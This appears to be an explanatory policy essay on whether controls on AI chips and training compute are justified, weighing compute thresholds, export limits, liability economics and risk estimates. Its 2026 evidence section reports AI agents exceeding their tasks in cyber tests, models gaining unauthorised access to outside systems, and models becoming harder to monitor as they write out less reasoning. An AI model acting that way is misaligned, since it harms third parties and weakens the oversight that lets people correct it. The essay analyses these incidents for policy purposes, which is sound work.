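# Are controls on AI chips and training compute justified?

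## What compute is and how it can be controlled

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. Compute governance is regulation that works through that hardware. A government might require companies to report any training run above a certain size, or forbid the sale of some chips to some buyers. The United States has done both. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later President Biden ordered developers to notify the government of very large training runs.

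Supporters of controls think hardware is the only ingredient of AI that a government can find, count and withhold. Critics reply that controls on hardware may fail to prevent the danger they target while giving the state a great deal of power over computing.

### Chips and data centres

An AI chip is a high-end processor for training and running AI models in data centres. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images on screens. Drawing an image and running a neural network both require a huge number of simple multiplications and additions, many of them at the same time. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began training neural networks on GPUs, and the current era of AI dates from then. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, is no longer the fastest AI chip, but analysts still use it as a unit of computing power.

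Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together over fast networks. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. A data center for such a cluster can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Most AI developers rent chips by the hour from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rather than own a data center. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *AI scaling*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

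FLOP and FLOP per second are often confused. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Rules use both measures. Biden's order, which President Trump later revoked, set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

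### From pretraining to inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one, and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Developers call the remaining error the loss. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures how well the raw model compresses text and does not reflect changes made to the model after pretraining.

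Training after pretraining also matters a good deal to a model's capability. Developers first show the model examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's figures, that three successive models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index.

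This later stage used to take little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, estimated that for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, training on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, it estimated that the later stages took about 20% of the total.

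Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a user or to take a step as an AI agent. A single answer needs very little compute compared with a training run, but models give billions of answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. A model's abilities depend on inference compute as well as training compute, because a model that gets more compute per task can try more approaches and check more of its work. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that running agents under looser compute limits changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

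### How much compute a model takes

For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six.

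Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. The formula also holds for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 3.15×10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14×10^23. Llama 3.1 405B, released four years after GPT-3, took about 120 times as much compute to train.

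A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 H100 chips running for ninety days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but in a real training run it reaches perhaps 40% of that, or 4×10^14, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip therefore performs roughly 3.1×10^21 operations. The 32,000 chips alone would draw about 22 megawatts. With 10,000 chips, the same run would last more than nine months.

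Regulators can use this second calculation to check the first, since a developer's chip-hours give an independent estimate of its FLOP. For the Llama model, 40% utilisation implies about 26 million chip-hours, and Meta reported about 31 million. Gaps like this are typical. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable for a rule with thresholds set in powers of ten, except for a company whose model is close to a threshold.

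Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N in the formula must count only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. For training on 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate about thirty times too high.

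The formula works poorly for reinforcement learning, because much of the compute goes into producing attempts for the model to learn from. AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move in practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that left out the practice games would miss nearly all of the program's training compute.

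In early 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. By late 2026, a training run of that size was well within reach of a large company. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) shipped by the chip company Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, enough for about sixty such runs at once. Yet most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's report on Kaplan's post.

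### Why hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 on, and grew about 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, since the computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double. The rest came from higher spending, which developers kept up because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size increase together.

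That makes compute important. It does not yet make it governable, and for that Sastry and colleagues point to four properties.

Compute is detectable in large quantities because tens of thousands of chips need a large building, a large power connection and usually many permits. A government can therefore find most such sites from public records or satellite images. But it cannot tell from the outside what the machines are doing, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers. A determined state could also hide AI chips underground or inside a factory.

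Compute is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip can also do only so much work at a time, so when one person uses it, less is left for others. By contrast, once data and algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. For this reason, the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute can also be measured. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. There is no comparable unit for ideas or research talent, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control researchers.

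The last property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market in data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needed to print the finest circuit patterns. A government that can influence any of these firms can influence nearly everyone downstream. Some of those figures are now out of date. Broadcom's shipments show that Nvidia has serious competition in chip design, and China is building its own supply chain. However, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large AI site in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

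Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and give no other input a single "high". These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which could gain from rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet. Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors raise this conflict themselves in a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, and call readers' suspicion healthy. A government's ability to control something is also no reason for it to do so, and they caution that "some things are better ungoverned."

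Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta added, the total was probably under half, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A rule that applies to every AI chip therefore mostly affects users who are not building frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

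### The comparison with uranium

People who favour compute controls often compare chips with uranium, and Sastry and colleagues develop the comparison in some detail. Miners dig up uranium ore, processing plants turn it into yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or, with more enrichment, material for bombs. In AI, factories make chips, and developers use them to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both have a bottleneck that outsiders can watch. Strictly, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge (the machine that enriches uranium) and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because a chip processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium.

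The nuclear precedent is somewhat encouraging. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency track nuclear material with serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections, and few countries have built nuclear weapons. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking rely on a single manufacturer. Each of the sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

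AI chips differ from uranium in several ways that matter for control. Uranium gives off radiation that border guards can detect and inspectors can use to determine a sample's exact composition, while a chip in a suitcase gives off no such radiation. Enriched uranium also has few uses, whereas the same AI model may help with chemistry, fiction writing and theft.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest because a trained model can be copied. Someone who steals a weapon design still has to get enriched uranium, and most would-be proliferators fail at that step, whereas anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can skip training. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps a few dozen for one copy of a large model. Controls on training compute can therefore affect who makes a dangerous model first, but they do little to limit who has it after the weights are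 out.

The compute needed for a given level of AI capability also keeps falling as training methods improve, whereas physics fixes how much enriched uranium a bomb of a given design needs. This is why Kaplan's disclosure about Claude caused some alarm. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure of under 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning, and called it really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26. Both users were guessing, because only Anthropic knows the actual numbers.

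### Five kinds of control

Compute thresholds impose legal duties on the developer of any model whose training compute exceeds a set amount. The developer may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights from theft. The threshold is used to select which models get a closer look, and does not itself forbid anything.

Limits on chip sales keep hardware away from particular countries or buyers. The main example is US export controls, which require sellers to get government permission before shipping advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to places such as China. The US government exempted consumer products like gaming chips so that the rules would apply to data centres.

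Features built into chips would let a manufacturer or government keep some control over them after they are sold. A chip might confirm which country it is in, or limit how many other chips it can connect to at high speed, so that a buyer could run models on it but not build a cluster to train a large one. Heim and colleagues also describe a more speculative device, a cryptographic "start switch" that several parties would have to activate together before a risky training run could begin.

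Access to model internals means letting outsiders examine a model's weights, its internal activity as it runs, and the records of its training. So far this happens mostly by agreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators and give them roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff. Such agreements have limits. METR, an outside evaluator, saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but before publication Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

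Caps on training forbid runs beyond a certain point, permanently or until some condition is met. The cap could be an amount of FLOP or some other measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries risks of its own.

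### What a control has to answer

These measures range from light requirements, such as filing a form about a training run, to heavy ones, such as using chips that report to a government. The same questions apply to all of them, and a control is hard to defend if the answer to any of those questions counts against it.

1. What harm does it aim to prevent? A catastrophe that nobody could compensate for afterwards may justify a rule in advance. Fraud usually calls for catching and punishing the fraudster.
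2. Does the thing it regulates track that harm? FLOP stands in for capability, and capability stands in for danger. Either link can fail.
3. Does it work? Buyers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and developers can find methods that need fewer of them.
4. What does it cost in liberty and money? That includes lost sales and delayed research, and also whatever else an official could do with the same power.
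5. Would less do? If reporting duties, safety tests or liability for damage would prevent the same harm, the heavier control has lost its justification.

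## Catastrophic harm as a reason to control compute in advance

Most accident law works after the event. A driver who hits a cyclist pays damages, and the prospect of paying makes drivers more careful. The main argument for controlling compute in advance is that this arrangement fails when the harm is larger than anything the responsible party could pay for. It runs as follows:

1. The threat of damages makes a company careful only up to the amount it can pay.
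2. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns.
3. A developer that faces only liability will therefore take too much risk.
4. So the state should require precautions beforehand, provided some exist that are worth their cost.

A catastrophe here means mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes three examples from President Biden's 2023 executive order: AI that helps non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, AI that enables powerful cyberattacks, and AI that evades human control through deception.

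Step 1 is well-established economics. Most of the dispute is about whether step 2 describes a real danger, and about the proviso in step 4.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment proof". Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed how this affects incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that plans to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may also spend too little on safety once it is built.

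In the model, x is the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society makes this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x)L

A company with assets y, where y is less than L, can lose only y. If it cares only about its average outcome, it minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it takes too little care. Shavell proves that a company with small enough assets takes no care at all.

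In an invented example, an AI developer has $500 billion in assets, and its models carry a 0.1% risk each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, about a third of annual US economic output. The expected harm is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The developer's liability is capped by its assets, so its expected liability is 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion a year, which is 5% of the expected harm.

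Suppose a safety measure costing $2 billion a year would halve the risk. It would reduce expected harm to society by $5 billion a year but the developer's expected liability by only $0.25 billion, so a developer guided by liability alone would skip it.

Even $500 billion overstates what an AI company could pay, because much of its value is its share price, which would collapse after a disaster on that scale. The developer's liability would rise with the harm only until it reached the company's assets. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed the people who would sue, the developer would pay nothing.

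Executives have other reasons to be careful, since a pandemic could kill them too. But they would bear only a tiny share of the harm, while their company pays the full cost of the precaution, and a rival that skips it may ship first.

A better objection is that developers also fail to capture most of the good they do. If a model speeds up medical research, patients get most of the benefit. When a developer decides whether to train the model at all, ignoring that benefit might roughly offset ignoring the harm to others. But the developer still has too little reason to take care, because the safety measure costs it $2 billion and saves it $0.25 billion, however much patients gain.

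### Repairs to liability

Could changes to liability law close the gap? Shavell goes through several, and none of them works well at this scale.

One option is to choose a different liability rule. Under strict liability a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care, which gives it a stronger incentive to be careful. If the safety measure cost $0.4 billion, the developer would skip it under strict liability, because the measure would reduce its liability by only $0.25 billion. Under negligence it would adopt the measure to escape the full $0.5 billion. At $2 billion it would skip the measure under either rule. A court applying the negligence rule must also know what due care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote in *Towards technical best practice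 for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. The post is partly a plan for developing better ones.

Compulsory insurance looks more promising. A fair premium would be $10 billion a year, so the developer would pay for the whole expected harm. It would not buy this policy voluntarily, because nineteen of every twenty premium dollars would cover losses it would not otherwise bear. But insurance makes the developer more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful it is and adjust the premium. Where the insurer can't, Shavell finds that full coverage may make the company less careful than it was without insurance, because its own assets are no longer at stake. And no insurer has $10 trillion, so the insurer would be judgment proof too.

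The state could instead require companies to hold enough assets to pay for the worst case. Shavell objects that this excludes companies willing to pay for the expected harm. His example is a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in damage but has expected losses of about $100,000. Requiring an AI developer to hold at least $10 trillion would amount to a ban.

That leaves criminal penalties, which are costly for society to impose, and direct safety regulation. Regulation doesn't depend on the company's wealth, but Shavell points out two weaknesses. It is only as good as the regulator's ability to write sensible rules, and it leaves companies too willing to engage in the risky activity, because a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the risk that remains. The second weakness applies to compute rules, though their supporters rarely mention it. A developer that passes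 every test at a compute threshold still doesn't pay for the danger the tests missed.

### From accident law to chips

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four considerations for deciding when the state should prefer regulation to liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run.

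The second and third considerations favour regulating frontier AI. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might never learn which model had helped, or whether any had. The cost of administering the rule also looks tolerable as long as it covers only a handful of developers.

The first consideration counts against advance control, because developers know far more about their models than any official does, and an official who knows little may forbid the wrong thing. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that neither regulation nor liability alone reduces risk by the right amount. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. This supports some advance control, but also keeping liability for companies that comply with it.

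Sastry and colleagues apply the argument to hardware. They note that governments have often preferred to tax or fine harmful conduct afterwards, and they call compute controls a blunt tool that acts well before any risks or benefits arise. They make an exception for harm too large for any actor to compensate for, which they say is often true of catastrophic risks and risks to national security (the US government's official ground for export controls). They would use compute controls only for risks of that kind.

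Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for the state to regulate the development of AI models instead of relying on rules about their use. First, a regulator would struggle to find every copy of a model, since running one takes few chips and thieves who steal the weights won't register them. Second, the damage can spread far beyond the place where a model runs. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen can email the design. A model that can spread itself like a computer worm could cause harm from inside the company that built it, before any release. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for regulating an earlier stage, since it covers ingredients as well as weapons.

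Developers may also fail to predict a dangerous ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may be right about the scoring, but many real harms are all-or-nothing too. For example, a slight improvement can make a nearly correct weapon recipe work. Developers therefore need to secure a model's weights before the dangerous ability appears.

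None of this shows that compute in particular is the right thing to regulate. Requiring every company with a biology model to test it for weapons knowledge would also be an advance control.

### Counting future generations, or not

People often associate concern about AI catastrophe with longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future should matter greatly in decisions today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

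If this argument works, it would easily justify a control that made everyone now alive much poorer, as well as any rival policy that somebody could link, however weakly, to human survival. The argument also assumes that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers reject.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley show how much of the case holds without counting benefits to future people. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. Agencies value small reductions in the risk of death by what people pay for them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

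The United States has about 333 million residents. A policy that cuts each resident's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, saves about 33,300 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth about $333 billion. This figure excludes people abroad and anyone born after the policy begins.

The probabilities are assumed. No one has measured the risk or how much a given policy would reduce it. The size of the reduction matters more than the size of the risk, because a chip rule that does nothing about a 5% risk is worth nothing. A rule that costs $50 billion returns more than six times its cost if it cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, but it loses money if it cuts the risk by 0.001 points.

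The same method counts deaths that a control causes. If a limit on training delayed new medicines and 33,300 people died as a result, those deaths would cancel the gain, though they would barely change Bostrom's sum.

So the argument for advance control doesn't depend on longtermism, though the case for some particular controls might. Filing a report about a training run costs little, and a small reduction in risk to people now alive would justify it. A halt to frontier training that lasted decades would cost enormous sums and lead to many deaths, and a supporter might have to count the benefits to future generations to justify it. Shulman and Thornley are wary of doing that, because they think a democratic government should not impose on its present citizens the sacrifices that a strict longtermist would demand.

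### Probabilities that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Car insurers can estimate risk from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. For human extinction by AI there are no past cases and no accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the published numbers are guesses made to look precise.

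The guesses also differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Their track records can't show which group is closer to the truth, because both forecasts will look right for as long as humanity survives.

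Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. They would rather build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm from AI, no matter who develops it.

People far more worried about AI risk than they are share their premise that it is hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, "to put it generously". She writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that the risk is hard to bound with confidence even over a period of months. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs but concede that nobody can quantify AI risk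 the way engineers quantify aviation risk.

Al Ramiah and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from that concession. They argue that governments should limit compute itself because tests for dangerous abilities can't catch failures that nobody has imagined. This conclusion is hasty, because if we don't know how models fail, we also don't know whether a given limit would prevent the failure. And if being unable to rule out a disaster were enough, it would justify pausing many other things too.

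One better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor comes from the liability arithmetic. The developer in the example would pay for only 5% of the harm it risks, whatever the probability, because $500 billion is 5% of $10 trillion. If the yearly risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, expected harm would be $10 million and expected liability $0.5 million, which is still 5%. The claim that liability under-deters therefore doesn't depend on reliable probabilities. The probabilities do affect how much this matters, because if the expected harm is negligible, so is the 95% that the developer wouldn't pay for.

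Another answer is to calculate how much a control must reduce risk to justify its cost. On the American figures above, a control costing $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk of death by three in a million, and one costing $1 trillion breaks even at three in ten thousand. A policymaker can't know the true reduction, but might reasonably believe that safety tests and better protection of model weights achieve the smaller one. They would need real evidence to believe that a control achieves the larger one.

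A government that does nothing because the estimates range from 0.38% to 3% is treating the probability as close to zero, and neither group in the tournament estimated it to be that low.

The political objection is the hardest to answer, and its strength depends on which control is proposed. Asking five wealthy companies to report their largest training runs restricts freedom very little. Telling every company in the world to stop training above some level of compute restricts it a lot, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to demand more than a survey of opinions to justify that. Reports and tests also produce some of the missing evidence.

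### Evidence from 2026

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, most evidence about AI systems escaping control came from theory and contrived experiments, but some now comes from practice.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards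 or training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

This matters for advance control because safety that comes from limited capability is temporary and weakens with each new model. A government could more comfortably wait if the low rating had been due mainly to good safeguards.

The review has limits as evidence. It covers only one company, and Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, although it removed nothing.

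A second, deeper review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines the danger that AI might speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its companion study, METR noted that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain how to combine it. These researchers had unusually good access to the facts, so better access alone won't give regulators a reliable probability of catastrophe.

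Meanwhile, some AI agents did things their operators had not intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident during one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests, in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. It described the incident as one of several across the sector.

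Anthropic found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The evaluation instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, then in August discovered a fourth, dating from January, in a set the scan had missed. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

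These incidents show that models sometimes act outside their instructions in the real world. They were not small catastrophes, and nobody can extrapolate from them to the probability of a large one. The models in Anthropic's four cases were also running without the cyber safeguards of its released products. The January case bears on liability as well, because the developer didn't know for about seven months what its model had done, and a victim who doesn't know either won't sue.

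AISI also reported in December that such behaviour is getting harder to catch. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes out while planning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is unsolved and that oversight therefore matters more.

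The finding strengthens the case for precautions before deployment, because the main alternative is catching misconduct during use. It gives less support to limits on chips or training compute. Requiring developers to keep their models' reasoning readable would address the problem more directly.

### Whether the risk is still "long-term"

Risks such as loss of control no longer fit the label "long-term" well, if the label refers to when the harm might arrive. Writers on AI policy long used it to distinguish these risks from near-term harms such as fraud and discrimination. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Cotra reports that some researchers and company leaders now think the risk is urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. AISI sees risks emerging earlier, during development.

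Forecasts can be wrong, and METR's reviewers still judged the risk low for the models of July 2026. But they were assessing existing models, whereas earlier writers had speculated about machines decades away. A government that takes five years to write a rule should expect several more generations of models before the rule is ready.

"Long-term" here describes how long the damage would last. Societies recover from pandemics, but people who had permanently lost control of powerful AI systems could not regain it through votes, lawsuits or legislation. This is a reason for prevention even for someone who gives no weight to people not yet born, because people alive today would live with the result for the rest of their lives.

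## Nearer harms, and which of them hardware rules can reach

Nearer harms are those that are happening now or will happen soon, on a smaller scale than a catastrophe. For example, scammers already use AI to write emails, and a data centre can keep its neighbours awake. Most of the doubts about probabilities that nobody can check don't apply to these harms, so supporters of compute controls might hope to base their case on them instead.

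Rules about chips or training runs work only against harms that depend on a lot of computing power. They will miss a harm that takes no more than a laptop, unless they are strict enough to cover laptops too.

### Fraud and synthetic media

The best evidence on fraud comes from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Puri asked how much compute a criminal would need to repeat some well-known scams and disinformation campaigns with small open models (those with fewer than 30 billion parameters).

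Puri first downloaded the test scores of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests. The model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Developers sometimes tune their models to do well on such tests, so the real improvement may be smaller.

Puri then costed four campaigns, each scaled to a real case:

- fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees, after a scam that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015
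- about 65,000 political posts, after a network of automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum
- about 100,000 fake nude images of the kind used in extortion
- telephone fraud with a cloned voice

Puri measured the work done for each kind of text, image and sound by a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip several generations old. Puri then ran simulations that varied message length, model size and the time available, and multiplied the upper estimates by ten and divided the lower ones by ten to allow for what the simulations left out.

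Ten V100s were enough for every campaign, even at the upper estimate, and they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. For much of the range, a single V100 or the chip in a high-end Apple desktop would be enough, and US export controls cover neither chip.

A compute threshold would miss these models as well. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7×10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of that.

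To test whether a government could set the limits lower, Puri estimated the compute needed for five ordinary workloads. At least two of them need less than a campaign of 65,000 posts, so Puri overstates the result in concluding that all five need more than any of the campaigns. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 7×10^16 FLOP to write 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each. By Puri's own estimates, transcribing a day's calls at a small call centre takes at most 10^14 FLOP, and screening a company's email for a day takes at most 10^15.

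The other workloads do support the conclusion. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, and training one advertising recommendation engine takes ten times more. A compute limit low enough to stop the posts would already block the protein predictions.

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved models this small are good enough for the job. But small models keep improving, and in experiments the study cites, people recognised fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

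Some people reply that limits on hardware would at least stop criminals from scaling up. Puri accepts this for mass surveillance and drone swarms, where more compute means more harm. Such limits help much less with fraud, where a single convincing message can empty a company's account. A bank that phones the customer before wiring the money prevents that loss, whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

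### Cyberattacks

Routine cyberattacks resemble fraud. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes the falling cost of these attacks largely to publicly available hacking software, combined with either cheap open models or access to commercial models through illegal resellers. It adds that the attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses.

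A chip rule does nothing about an open model that attackers have already downloaded. The resellers are easier to reach, because the models they sell run in a data centre and the company hosting them can cut off an account. But that calls for checks on customers, regardless of the size of the training run.

New hacking abilities are different. In December 2026, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. A compute threshold can catch a new ability if it appears first in the largest models. The developer would have to test the model for hacking skill, protect its weights and perhaps warn software companies before release.

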